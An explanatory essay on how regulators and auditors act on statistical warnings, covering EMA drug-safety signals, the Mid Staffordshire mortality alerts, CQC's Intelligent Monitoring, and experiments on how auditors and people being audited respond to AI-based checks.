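Instead of sending a separate notification, companies could report a signal by applying to change the product information or by including it in a periodic safety report due within six months. The separate notifications therefore left out signals handled in these ways, including some of the clearest ones, and do not necessarily show that the companies were poor at spotting problems.

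The EU abolished these notifications in August 2025. Companies must still monitor the database, as EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains, but they now handle what they find through their own procedures and the usual applications and safety reports. However, EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) tells companies to notify regulators within three working days of recognising a problem serious enough to need urgent action.

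### From detection to recommendation

Module IX divides the work into steps and assigns each decision. The central role belongs to EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). For each medicine with an EU-wide authorisation, one PRAC member acts as rapporteur, or lead assessor. For nationally authorised medicines, one country can lead the work on a substance on behalf of the others.

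| Step | Question | Who decides | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this pair deserve a closer look? | EMA, for substances in any medicine with EU-wide authorisation; otherwise national authorities | method, frequency and the reasons for them |
| Validation | Is there enough evidence of a new or changed link to continue? | EMA or the national authority | description of each valid signal in a shared tracking system |
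| Confirmation | Should the PRAC discuss it? | rapporteur or responsible country, within 30 days | the reasons, if the answer is no |
| Prioritisation | Is an assessment needed, and how urgently? | PRAC | timetable and choice of procedure |
| Assessment | Do the data call for action? | PRAC, after a report by the rapporteur it appoints | assessment report |
| Recommendation | What should happen? | PRAC | published recommendation |

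At validation, staff read the case reports behind the ratio. Suppose that four of the 20 seizure reports are duplicates, six concern patients with epilepsy, and three concern patients who also took another medicine known to cause seizures. In two of the remaining seven, the seizures stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine and returned when the patient took it again. Those two reports are probably better evidence than the ratio of 5.1. If all 16 patients had had epilepsy, staff might have dismissed the signal.

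The ratio still counts as evidence at this stage, but it is one of many factors. Staff also consider whether the timing fits, whether higher doses produce more reactions, whether there is a plausible biological mechanism and how many people use the medicine.

Module IX states that not every statistical flag needs investigation, and that a medicine-event pair without a flag may still need it. Even confirming a signal means only that the PRAC should examine whether the medicine caused the event. A flag can therefore bring a pair to someone's attention, but it isn't enough by itself to move the case forward.

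During the assessment, the company normally has two months to submit data, such as trial results and a review of all known cases. The PRAC takes two more months to assess them and may ask for another round of data. A company that has supplied data can comment on the rapporteur's preliminary report before the committee decides.

The recommendation is the first document in this process that resembles a finding. It may be to add a new warning, conduct a study, send a letter to doctors or take no action. If it would change the terms of an EU-wide authorisation, EMA's committee for human medicines must endorse it. For other medicines, national authorities take the necessary steps.

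EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), which covers companies' periodic safety reports, requires evidence against a causal link before a company calls a signal refuted. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company should keep following the signal. It may not discard a case merely because the reporting doctor thought the medicine was not to blame, so one person's opinion cannot settle the matter any more than a ratio can.

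Officials are also expected to explain their decisions more fully than Ukrainian auditors do when they pass over a flagged tender. Under EMA's guidance, organisations should record their decisions and reasons at every step. A rapporteur who declines to confirm a signal should send the reasons to EMA and the whole PRAC, and EMA shares them with the companies concerned. Most of these instructions use the word "should", which in EMA's guidelines means guidance and not a legal requirement.

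Module IX dates from 2017 and still describes the abolished company notifications. EMA scheduled an update for the second quarter of 2026, but in late August its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page still listed the revision as upcoming.

### How many signals led to warnings in 2025

Most potential signals ended at EMA's first review:

| Outcome of EMA's 2025 reviews | Potential signals | Share |
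|---|---|---|
| Not validated, closed | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Review continuing | 175 | 14.6% |
| Assessed by the PRAC | 33 | 2.7% |

Excluding unfinished reviews, about one in 31 potential signals reached the PRAC. National authorities validated another 27, which brought the committee's total to 60. EudraVigilance data formed part of the evidence for about 85 percent of these.

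By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 signals had led to a recommendation to change the product information. The PRAC considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12, and 21 were still under assessment. The remaining signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review of the vaccine. Two-thirds of the 39 signals with an outcome resulted in new or changed product information.

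The recommendations ranged widely in importance. One added eyelash growth to the product information for afatinib, a cancer medicine. Another concerned clozapine, an antipsychotic already known to cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. New evidence about that risk led to a change in its product information and a letter to health professionals.

The committee's success rate, like the 92 percent violation rate in Ukraine, reflects earlier filtering, so it is weak evidence about the original flags. Outsiders also learn little about the 894 closed signals, because EMA's guidance provides for publishing the signals that the PRAC discusses but not those that staff reject earlier.

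However, a wrong rejection can be corrected later. Patients keep taking the medicine and doctors keep sending reports, so a real side effect may reappear in a later monitoring report with stronger evidence. By contrast, a tax inspector who leaves a return unopened gets no second chance with that return. The delay in recognizing a side effect can still harm patients, and a rare reaction may never generate enough reports.

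The number of potential signals has fallen by 36 percent since 2020, when EMA reviewed 1,888. Better filtering, stricter reviewers or fewer new problems could explain the drop, but the annual totals alone are not enough to tell which.

### Automating the reading

An algorithm looks for likely duplicate reports before anyone calculates a ratio, because several companies may report the same patient. EMA assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, but the number of merged reports roughly doubled to 106,666. EMA attributes part of the increase to a change in how the algorithm weighs similarities, which made it more precise.

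Errors in handling duplicates can affect the later steps. If the software misses a duplicate, four reports of a reaction may be counted as five and trigger a flag, but reviewers would catch the mistake when they read the cases. If staff merge two different patients because their records look alike, five reports become four and the flag disappears, so reviewers might never open the file.

EMA and national authorities are also testing AI for work that requires reading. A joint group on signal detection methods has run pilots on automatic literature review and "automatic case adjudication", which presumably means having software judge whether a report supports a link between a medicine and a harm. The annual report gives no accuracy figures for either. In December 2025, EMA introduced new software for detecting and validating signals, initially for its own staff and a few national authorities.

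Several general rules in Module IX and its addendum would apply to AI, although neither document contains rules specific to it. Signal detection should always involve clinical judgement. Organisations should test a detection system on the database where they will use it, check each component as well as the whole, and repeat the tests as the data change. Qualified staff should do the work and record the reasons for each decision. The joint group has discussed a similar sequence for AI tools, in which regulators would validate a tool before introducing it.

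Automating literature review would need particular care because that review supplied more than a quarter of EMA's potential signals in 2025. If a program discards the first published account of a new side effect, EMA staff may not notice. They could estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the discarded articles, but the sample would have to be large because such mistakes are rare.

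## Hospital inspection in England

European medicines regulators treat a statistical warning as a reason to read the cases behind it, and English hospital regulators meant to do the same with warnings about deaths. At Stafford hospital in the West Midlands, however, the managers responsible for the care in question were the first to interpret the warnings, and they mostly blamed clerical errors. Meanwhile, patients, relatives and staff were complaining about the care itself.

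In March 2008 the Healthcare Commission, England's hospital regulator until 2009, began investigating Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, the public organisation that ran Stafford hospital within the National Health Service (NHS). The commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) reports that receptionists with no clinical training made the first assessment of emergency patients. Nurses in the emergency assessment unit had no training in reading the heart monitors, and some patients with broken hips waited from Friday to Monday or Tuesday for an operation.

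### How a mortality alert works

A mortality alert flags an unusually high number of deaths among patients with the same condition or operation. Stafford's alerts came from the Healthcare Commission's own analysts and from the Dr Foster Unit, a research group at Imperial College London.

Clerks called coders translate each patient's notes into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Software combines the codes with details such as age, sex and other illnesses to estimate the patient's risk of dying, based on national results. The sum of these risks is the expected number of deaths. For example, if 50 patients each have a 10 percent risk and 20 each have a 25 percent risk, the expected number is ten. If 15 die, the standardised mortality ratio is 150, where 100 means as many deaths as expected.

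A ratio for a whole year can hide a recent deterioration, so the Imperial system uses a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which changes with every patient. In its standard form, the chart tests whether the odds of death have risen by a chosen factor R. For a patient with risk p:

- after a death, add ln[R / (1 − p + R × p)]
- after a survival, add ln[1 / (1 − p + R × p)], which is a negative number.

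The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset later bad ones. If R is 2, the death of a patient with a 1 percent risk of dying adds 0.68, while the death of one with a 50 percent risk adds 0.29.

Suppose a hospital treats patients in groups of ten, each with a 10 percent risk of dying. If one patient in each group dies, as expected, the chart stays near zero. If two die, it rises by about 0.43 per group. With a hypothetical threshold of 4, the chart would signal after the tenth group, when 20 patients had died instead of the expected ten.

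From April 2007, the Dr Foster Unit wrote to the chief executive of any trust whose death rate crossed its threshold and sent the regulator a copy. Jarman (2013), who helped design the method, describes the threshold as a death rate double the national one over three months, with a chance of a false alarm below 1 in 1,000. Figures later published for the unit's four letters to Stafford in 2007 look less decisive. The chance of a false alarm was 2 to 5 in 1,000, and in two cases the death rate was less than double the national one. The number of excess deaths ranged from about four to twelve.

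Even a strict threshold produces false alarms if there are enough charts. The system now covers 122 diagnoses and procedures. If each chart had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, a single trust would have one about every eight years, but 150 trusts together would have 18 a year.

### Seven alerts in five months

An alert could not start an inspection by itself. The Commission's analysts first checked whether errors in the data might explain it. If they still had concerns, they wrote to the trust for an explanation, and in many cases the reply satisfied them. When it did not, they could pass the case to the investigations team.

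Stafford had seven alerts between July and November 2007:

| Month | Patients | Source | What the Commission did or concluded by January 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | operations on part of the small intestine | Dr Foster Unit | wrote to the trust; suspected miscoding |
| August | aneurysms of the aorta and other arteries | Dr Foster Unit | wrote to the trust and got no reply; suspected coding |
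| August | peritonitis and intestinal abscess | Dr Foster Unit | overlooked it until November; suspected double counting |
| August | diabetes | Healthcare Commission | suspected coding |
| September | epilepsy and convulsions | Healthcare Commission | closed it, then reopened it because of the other alerts |
| October | repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm | Healthcare Commission | passed it to the investigations team with the rest |
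| November | other circulatory disease | Dr Foster Unit | noticed that many cases had only an unspecified code |

The regulator therefore had its own doubts about most of these flags. It also had trouble getting answers. The chief executive promised a report on the first alert in September. After two letters from the Commission, the trust gave a copy to the regulator's local team in November, but a review of the central file in January recorded that no copy had arrived.

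The Commission changed its mind because of the number of alerts. It calculated that they were extremely unlikely to all be false alarms. The calculation accounted for chance, but not for a fault common to the whole trust. If coders routinely left out patients' other illnesses, the software would underestimate the risk in every department, and that one fault could set off many alerts.

### The coding explanation

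The trust's explanation was plausible because its coding was poor. An outside review in early 2007 found inaccurate codes and unrecorded illnesses, and the coding manager had been on long-term sick leave. Six witnesses from the trust still offered coding as an explanation to the public inquiry years later, according to Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?*.

Managers also had an earlier warning to explain away. In April 2007, a guide to English hospitals gave the trust a ratio of 127 for 2005/06. The regional health authority commissioned a university study of the method behind such ratios. The researchers never ruled out poor care as a cause of a high ratio, but the argument over statistics drew attention away from that possibility. When the regulator raised its alerts in January 2008, a senior official at the authority proposed asking the regulator to justify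 them, given the alerts' high rate of false positives.

The Healthcare Commission tested in several ways whether miscoding explained Stafford's high death rate. The simplest was to compare death rates without risk adjustment, since miscoding cannot change whether a patient died. In 2007/08, 8.1 percent of Stafford's adult emergency patients died in hospital, compared with 5.3 percent nationally. The rate was higher both among people under 75 (3.5 percent against 2.3) and among those aged 75 or over (16.0 against 11.9), so it was not high simply because Stafford's patients were older. Deaths within 30 days of admission, in or out of hospital, were also higher than expected, so late discharges did not explain the result either.

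Mortality among emergency patients at Stafford remained high as coding improved. By early 2008, Stafford recorded 4.4 diagnoses per emergency stay, above the national average of 4.0. The standardised mortality ratio for emergency patients fell from 145 in 2005/06 to 127 in 2007/08, perhaps partly because coding was more complete, but 127 was still significantly high. The ratio for planned admissions was normal throughout, so a coding fault could explain the pattern only if it affected emergency patients far more than others.

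The trust had also reviewed the notes of patients who died, and generally concluded that the deaths were predictable and the care sound. The Commission's clinical advisers read about 30 sets of notes, including eight that the trust had already reviewed, and in many they found at least one unsatisfactory element of treatment or monitoring. A hospital that reviews its own care in response to a flag may therefore miss a problem, even when it is visible in the notes.

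Changes in coding can also lower a hospital's mortality ratio without any fall in deaths. If 120 patients die and the software's expected number is 100, the ratio is 120. If coders then classify more patients as receiving palliative care, which implies a high risk of death, the expected number could rise to 120 and the ratio would fall to 100. Use of this code rose sharply at Stafford and two other West Midlands trusts in 2008. Stafford's coding manager denied that she had changed practice because of the investigation, and one of the other trusts said that its coders had misread an instruction.

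Whatever caused Stafford's ratio to fall, the results were confusing. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reports that the 2009 edition of the same hospital guide ranked the trust ninth safest in England the year regulators called it appalling.

### Complaints that nobody added up

Human warnings about Stafford came before the alerts and were more specific. In 2003, visiting specialists warned that when children arrived at the emergency department by their own transport, nobody assessed how urgent their cases were. The trust produced an action plan, but there is no sign that anyone followed it up. A nurse who later raised serious concerns about the department received no effective support or protection.

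The Healthcare Commission also handled complaints that hospitals had failed to resolve. In August 2006, it noted that it had sent 19 of the 28 complaints about Stafford back to the trust for more work, the second-highest proportion in the country. Nobody combined such figures with the mortality alerts. The government had led the Commission to expect at most 5,000 complaints a year, but over 8,000 arrived in the first. Its staff could draw national lessons from the complaints but couldn't analyse trends at individual trusts.

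A complaint about an unanswered call bell is weak evidence about a whole hospital, because every hospital has some unhappy patients. A survey of all kinds of patients is therefore useful. In the Commission's 2007 survey of inpatients, the trust was among the worst fifth on 39 of 62 questions, including whether patients felt that staff treated them with dignity.

The Commission's own annual ratings were more favourable. For 2006/07 the trust got "fair" for quality of services and "fully met" for core standards. Both the local body that paid for hospital care and the regional health authority later said these ratings had reassured them. In October 2008, with the investigation well under way, the Commission published a rating of "good" for quality, based largely on the trust's self-assessment.

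### What opened the investigation

In January 2008, the Commission's analysts reviewed everything they held on the trust's mortality and wrote to demand more information. Four days later, Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, granted the trust foundation status, which gave it more independence. Monitor did not know that an investigation might be coming. The Commission's regional office knew about the trust's application for foundation status but had not told headquarters.

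The Commission visited the trust and announced a full investigation in March. It gave four reasons: more emergency patients were dying than expected, the trust's explanation was unconvincing, local people were worried about the care of elderly patients, and the trust might be unwilling or unable to fix the problem itself. Kmietowicz (2008) reported that week, in *Watchdog scrutinises apparently high death rates at NHS trust*, that the Commission would not say which period it was examining.

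Accounts differ on which kind of warning mattered more. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (2018) describes the alerts as critical in triggering the investigation, but it was written by members of the group that runs the system. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), led by the barrister Robert Francis, concluded that the truth emerged partly through attention to mortality rates but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

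The four reasons suggest that the two kinds of warning served different purposes. The alerts gave the regulator a reason to question the trust, whose poor answers left the matter unresolved. The complaints made it harder to believe that the problem was confined to the paperwork. Once the Commission announced its investigation, 103 patients and relatives came forward, 99 of them with criticisms. Although they were not a representative sample, they told inspectors which wards to look at, information that a mortality ratio for emergency patients could not provide.

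The ratio also could not measure how many patients had died because of poor care. Full Fact explains that deaths above the expected number are not necessarily avoidable, and that judging whether a death was avoidable requires reading the patient's notes.

### What later alerts found

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) replaced the Healthcare Commission in April 2009 and continued to receive the Imperial alerts. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts from April 2007 to October 2016, of which the unit sent 654 to trusts after checking them. The researchers then read the CQC's correspondence about 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC had pursued 154 of these, with the following results:

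| Result | Alerts | Share of those pursued |
|---|---|---|
| Trust reviewed patients' notes | 140 | 91% |
| Review found care that could be improved | 106 | 69% |
| Trust thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes | 38 | 25% |
| Trust produced a full action plan | 118 | 77% |

The figure of 69 percent may overstate the alerts' precision because, like the violation rate in Ukraine, it could include many minor faults. Counting only failings that might have affected outcomes gives 25 percent. Neither figure shows how much the alerts improved on chance, because there was no comparison group of hospitals without an alert. Both also rely on trusts to judge themselves, which had produced false reassurance at Stafford.

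Action plans are even weaker evidence that an alert was right. At least 12 trusts wrote plans in response to alerts even though the reviews had found nothing to improve. A trust may write a plan because the regulator expects one.

Other results give the system some support. Alerts were more common where patients were less satisfied and hospitals were more crowded or short of staff, so they appear to reflect something about a hospital's condition. Mortality also fell after an alert. But the regulator's investigations took about nine months on average, and the researchers suggest that trusts often noticed the problem and acted before they received a letter.

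The fall could also be partly due to chance. An alert comes when deaths are at their highest, and part of any such peak is bad luck. If a ward normally has 10 deaths a quarter and happens to have 20, the next quarter will probably be closer to 10 whatever its managers do. The unit could have separated this effect from real improvement by withholding a random selection of letters, but that would have left some hospitals unwarned about possible danger to patients.

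The CQC publishes alerts only after it has closed them. In *Regulator publishes closed mortality outlier alerts for the first time*, it explains that it does not want to publish information it isn't sure about. This protects hospitals from false alarms, but patients choosing a hospital cannot see a warning while it might still matter to them.

### From mortality to Intelligent Monitoring

After the Francis inquiry reported in February 2013, the government asked Bruce Keogh, the NHS's medical director, to review hospitals with persistently high mortality. Keogh selected 14 trusts that had been outliers for two years running. Eleven went into special measures, a regime of close supervision and outside help. Keogh's teams visited no trusts with low mortality, so the review doesn't show how many of those would have failed the same examination.

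In October 2013, the CQC introduced a broader triage tool called Intelligent Monitoring. It used about 150 indicators, including mortality, infections, waiting times, surveys of patients and staff, complaints, and concerns raised by whistleblowers. A nurse's concern could therefore count toward a flag alongside the statistics.

For each indicator, a trust could show no evidence of risk, a risk (one point) or an elevated risk (two points). The CQC divided each trust's total points by the maximum possible. A hypothetical trust with 95 applicable indicators, five risks and three elevated risks would have 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 points out of 190, or 5.8 percent. The CQC used these scores to place trusts in six bands, with band 1 for the highest risk.

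The CQC used the bands to help decide which trusts to inspect first. Large teams of inspectors, including doctors and nurses, then visited each trust and rated it outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate, so the bands could not determine the rating. The CQC planned to inspect every acute trust, and even those with low scores eventually had a visit. This largely avoided selective verification and made it possible to test the score.

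### The score against the ratings

In *Intelligent Monitoring?*, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2017, Alex Griffiths and three colleagues at King's College London compared each trust's risk score with the rating it received at the inspection that followed. They found no statistically significant relationship.

In a simpler test, bands 1 to 3 counted as high risk and bands 4 to 6 as low risk. Eleven high-risk trusts turned out to be good or outstanding, while 43 low-risk trusts required improvement or were inadequate. The bands classified only 47.6 percent of trusts correctly.

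A narrower test asked whether band 1 picked out the inadequate trusts. It identified six of the 13, with an overall accuracy of 72.8 percent. These figures imply a sample of 103 trusts, of which 75 were correctly classified:

| | Inadequate | Better than inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | 6 | 21 |
| Bands 2 to 6 | 7 | 69 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a tool for scheduling inspections. A tool that never flagged any trust would have been right about 90 of the 103 trusts, or 87 percent, but useless to inspectors. A better measure is how many inadequate trusts inspectors would reach early. If they had visited the 27 trusts in band 1 first, they would have found six of the 13 inadequate trusts, compared with an expected number between three and four if they had chosen 27 at random. Band 1 may therefore have contained some useful information, but with so few inadequate trusts, chance could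 easily account for the difference. Inspectors who relied on it would also have left more than half of the inadequate trusts until later.

Griffiths and his colleagues concluded that the CQC could not use the tool to set priorities. The regulator said the bands were not judgements about care, only a guide to where to look and what to ask. That is a fair answer to anyone who treated band 1 as a verdict, but a weaker defence of using the bands to schedule inspections, because a guide to where to look is useful only if it points to the right places more often than chance does.

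The CQC replaced Intelligent Monitoring with CQC Insight, which tracked changes in performance over time and gave inspectors more detail about individual services. Inspectors considered this information together with a trust's previous ratings and what local staff knew about the trust. The change made a single score less important, but it also made the data's contribution harder to test, because outsiders could not easily tell which information had prompted a visit.

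### Ratings as a yardstick

The comparison assumes that inspectors' ratings are correct, but two teams could see a hospital on different days or disagree about how bad a problem is. If inspectors gave the wrong rating to one trust in five, a score that identified poor trusts perfectly would appear to be wrong about 20 percent of the time. Unreliable ratings could therefore hide some predictive power, though inspectors would have to make a great many mistakes to produce an accuracy of 47.6 percent.

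Inspectors who expected trouble at a band 1 hospital might also have looked harder and given it a lower rating. This would make the score look like a better predictor than it was, as with seismic analysts who start from the software's list. Griffiths and his colleagues still found no clear relationship between scores and ratings, so this bias would strengthen their conclusion.

A trust could also respond to a bad score by fixing problems before the inspectors came. Its "good" rating would then count as an error by the tool, even if the warning had been correct and useful. A single rating covers many services, so a trust with one dangerous ward and several excellent ones might look average.

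Stafford shows that the apparent accuracy of a warning depends on what it is compared with. In 2008, its mortality alerts would have looked like false alarms when compared with the regulator's annual ratings, which were based on self-assessment. The later ratings deserve more trust because they came from inspections. A better test would have clinicians review a random sample of patients' notes from hospitals in every band, without knowing the scores.

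### The early-warning systems of 2025

In June 2025, the Department of Health and Social Care announced that the NHS in England would trial an AI early-warning system for patient safety. Under the plan, software would search routine hospital data and reports from community services staff for patterns of deaths, serious injuries or abuse. If it flagged a concern, the CQC would send a specialist team to inspect. Human inspectors would still have to establish what was wrong, but a flag could lead to a visit much faster than the letters about Stafford did.

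Staff reports have a potential advantage over mortality alerts because staff can describe neglect long before it shows up in death rates. But this depends on staff writing the reports. At Stafford, the visiting specialists heard in 2003 that some staff had stopped filling in the forms because they had so little confidence in the incident reporting system. Software could mistake such a hospital for a safe one, so it would need to treat an unusually low number of reports as a possible warning too.

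The same announcement included a Maternity Outcomes Signal System, which NHS trusts were to start using in November 2025. It would use near real-time data to flag higher-than-expected rates of stillbirth, newborn death and brain injury.

Even with fresh data, a warning can be slow because these events are rare. Suppose a maternity unit has 3,000 births a year and a normal rate of two such events per 1,000 births, or six a year. If the rate doubles, the unit will have one event a month. On a CUSUM chart like the one above, each event adds about 0.69, but the month's other 249 births subtract about 0.50. The total therefore rises by only 0.19 a month and takes around 21 months to reach a threshold of 4. Halving the threshold would cut the delay to about ten months but cause more false alarms. The NHS system may use a different method, but any method has to trade speed against false alarms.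 A midwife who notices that colleagues are misreading babies' heart traces could raise the alarm the same day.

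## Financial audit and contrary evidence from AI

Managers at Stafford's hospital explained away statistical warnings about deaths. Financial auditors face a similar problem when their evidence contradicts a company's accounts and its managers have an explanation. The auditors have to decide how much to believe the evidence and how much to believe the managers, and the company pays their fee.

Software can raise a warning in an audit in two main ways. It may search the company's journal entries, the individual records behind the accounts, and mark unusual ones, such as a large entry posted at midnight. Or a model may estimate a figure, such as a bank's likely loan losses, and produce a different result from management's. A marked entry is mostly useful for deciding where to look, while a contrary estimate is already evidence that the accounts are wrong, so an auditor who discounts it too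 heavily may approve an overstated profit.

### The same estimate from a person or a machine

In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues tested whether auditors give a contrary estimate less weight when it comes from AI. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, 170 audit seniors worked on a hypothetical audit of a bank's allowance for loan losses, which is the amount a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. If the allowance is too small, the bank's profit looks too large.

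All participants received the same evidence from their own firm, which suggested that the allowance was too small. The researchers told some that it came from the firm's in-house valuation specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system. They described the accuracy, reliability and calibration of both sources in identical words, so the descriptions gave participants no reason to think one was better.

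The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the collateral behind its loans. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts used their judgement and various methods. In the other, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly to all the collateral. Participants then proposed an adjustment to the allowance.

Auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the contrary evidence came from AI, particularly when management's inputs were relatively objective. The earlier version of the paper reports this aversion to AI evidence only when the bank had used the structured, data-based process, not when it had relied on its staff's judgement. The direction of the effect is therefore clearer than how widely it applies.

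The proposed explanation is that people weigh competing evidence against each other, so that when one side becomes more persuasive the other loses influence. In simplified form,

adjustment = weight on the firm's evidence × (firm's estimate − management's estimate).

Suppose a bank's management sets its allowance at $100 million and the audit firm's estimate is $130 million. An auditor who gives the firm's evidence a weight of 60 percent proposes an adjustment of $18 million. If management's structured process and the estimate's AI source together reduce that weight to 40 percent, the adjustment falls to $12 million, and the bank reports $6 million more in profit before tax. These amounts are invented, but the pattern matches the results. Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when its process was structured, whether the contrary estimate came from AI or a human specialist. This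 higher rating led to smaller adjustments when the estimate came from AI rather than from a human specialist.

A structured process can still be biased. In the experiment, the bank had selected the market data, and a bank could choose favorable data and then apply them consistently. An auditor impressed by the consistency might not question the choice of data.

The case had no true loss figure, so the experiment does not show what the right adjustment would have been. Auditors may have trusted the human specialists too much rather than the AI too little. However, the earlier version notes that US regulators had criticised auditors for relying too little on human specialists. If the participants also did this, relying even less on the AI's evidence would have made their adjustments worse.

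### When the aversion weakens or reverses

Later work suggests the effect depends on the circumstances. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) argue that auditors probably use the source as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking deeply about the evidence. If so, a tired auditor close to a deadline might discount a machine's estimate more than an auditor with time to work through it.

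How a firm describes its AI may also matter. Commerford and Jenny Ulla, who both worked on the original experiment, studied algorithms' adaptability (roughly, their capacity to adjust as they learn). Gies College of Business (2025), where Ulla works, reports that how a firm describes this adaptability influences how much people trust and rely on the tool. It advises firms to be open about adaptability, uncertainty and human oversight.

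In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla also say that professionals' reluctance to follow algorithms depends heavily on context. They distinguish decisions about running a business from decisions about what to report to outsiders. A manager might accept a model's forecast for ordering stock but hesitate to put the same model's valuation in the published accounts.

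AI can make contrary evidence more persuasive to the managers being audited. *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which managers whose own companies used AI recorded larger adjustments to a complex estimate when the auditor used AI than when the auditor did not. Yet managers in the paper's survey seemed unsure how their auditors' use of AI would benefit their companies.

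The two responses could offset each other, since auditors and managers usually discuss an adjustment before the company records it. For example, if an auditor proposes $18 million on a human specialist's evidence and the company accepts 60 percent, it records $10.8 million. If the auditor proposes $12 million on AI evidence and the company accepts all of it, the final adjustment is larger. No experiment described here follows the same case from the auditor's proposal to the final accounts, so it is unclear which response would have the larger effect.

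### Cheating when a machine may check

People may also behave differently before an audit if they expect a machine to check them. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested this with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. Almost everyone drew a 2, because 95 of the 100 cards showed that number. One student per session won €15 times the number they reported, so a winner who had drawn a 2 could earn €30 honestly or claim €90 by reporting a 6.

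The winner then faced a possible check. The chance of a check was one in ten for each point reported, so reporting a 6 meant a 60 percent chance. If the check exposed an overstatement, a second draw decided whether to penalise it, with larger overstatements at greater risk. The overall chance of a penalty works out as

(reported/10) × (reported − true)/reported = (reported − true)/10.

A penalised winner who had drawn a 2 received €15. The average prize for such a winner therefore depended on the report as follows:

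| Number reported | Chance of a penalty | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 0% | €30 |
| 3 | 10% | €42 |
| 4 | 20% | €51 |
| 5 | 30% | €57 |
| 6 | 40% | €60 |

Reporting a 6 paid the most on average, but only €3 more than reporting a 5, and it was riskier. A cautious cheater who knew the rules therefore had a reason to report less than a 6.

Some students learned that a person would carry out the procedure, and others learned that an algorithm would. Within each group, some knew the rules, while others knew only that the person or algorithm would decide whether to check and whether to penalise. The actual chances of being checked and penalised were the same for everyone.

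| | Person, rules disclosed | Machine, rules disclosed | Person, rules undisclosed | Machine, rules undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Honest | 52% | 51% | 61% | 42% |
| Overstated, but below 6 | 35% | 39% | 19% | 11% |
| Reported a 6 | 13% | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Average overstatement, all students | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Whether a person or a machine checked them made little difference when students knew the rules. Among students who did not know the rules, those facing a machine overstated by about one point more on average than those facing a person, and nearly half of those facing a machine claimed the maximum. The four groups differed more clearly in how much students cheated than in the share who cheated, which did not differ significantly.

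Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that lying to a person feels more shameful, while lying to an opaque machine may feel more like gambling. Their main test compares only the students who cheated. This weakens the benefit of random assignment, because having a person or a machine as the checker may affect who cheats. But the difference between person and machine under undisclosed rules was also significant when they included honest students.

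The evidence is still limited. Each group with undisclosed rules had only two sessions, so one unusual session could have affected the result. The participants were students who risked winning less but not losing their own money, whereas a taxpayer who cheats risks a fine. The experimenter also looked at the winner's card in every group, so even the machine's check involved a person.

This result gives tax authorities and other bodies that announce automated checks a reason to explain how the checks work. A vague statement that "an algorithm will review your return" may encourage people already willing to cheat to tell larger lies. But publishing exact thresholds could help people stay just below them, and students who knew the rules were more likely to cheat by a moderate amount. An authority could instead explain that large discrepancies attract more attention and that staff examine flagged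 returns, though the experiment did not test such partial disclosure.

Software can check far more returns than staff can, which is the main reason an authority might expect automation to deter cheating. The study did not test this either, because the students' chance of detection was the same with a person as with a machine. An authority that goes from checking 2 percent of returns to all of them might reduce cheating even if people feel less ashamed of lying to software.

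### When a tool flags hundreds of items

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) sets out what auditors must do when they use software to analyse electronic records. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. They do not deal specifically with AI, but their general duties would presumably apply when auditors use an AI tool for this kind of analysis.

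The PCAOB adopted the new rules partly because its inspectors had found auditors who failed to properly evaluate items flagged by automated tools. These tools can examine every transaction in an account and may flag dozens or hundreds. Under the rules, when a test of details (a check of individual items in an account) turns up items that need further investigation, the auditor should determine whether they point to a misstatement or to a weakness in the company's controls. The auditor has to consider the items both separately and together.

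Suppose a tool compares 200,000 customer invoices with payments and finds 400 mismatches. The auditor learns that 340 involve foreign customers and reflect exchange-rate changes. She may be able to treat these as a group by checking that the contracts allow such differences and that the company accounted for them correctly. The other 60 have no common cause, so grouping them may not be appropriate. If each overstates sales by $20,000, the total is $1.2 million, which could matter even though no single error does.

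Several commenters asked whether auditors could examine a sample of the flagged items or had to test them all. The PCAOB declined to set a rule for every situation. Auditors choose the type and amount of work, as long as it produces enough evidence for the purpose of the test.

The duty also extends to items the auditor did not select. If she tests only sales above $50,000, she must consider whether the smaller ones could contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to users of the accounts. If that is reasonably possible, she must test for it. This gives her less reason to choose criteria that flag few items just to reduce her work. She still has room for judgement, because she decides both which items to select and what is reasonably possible.

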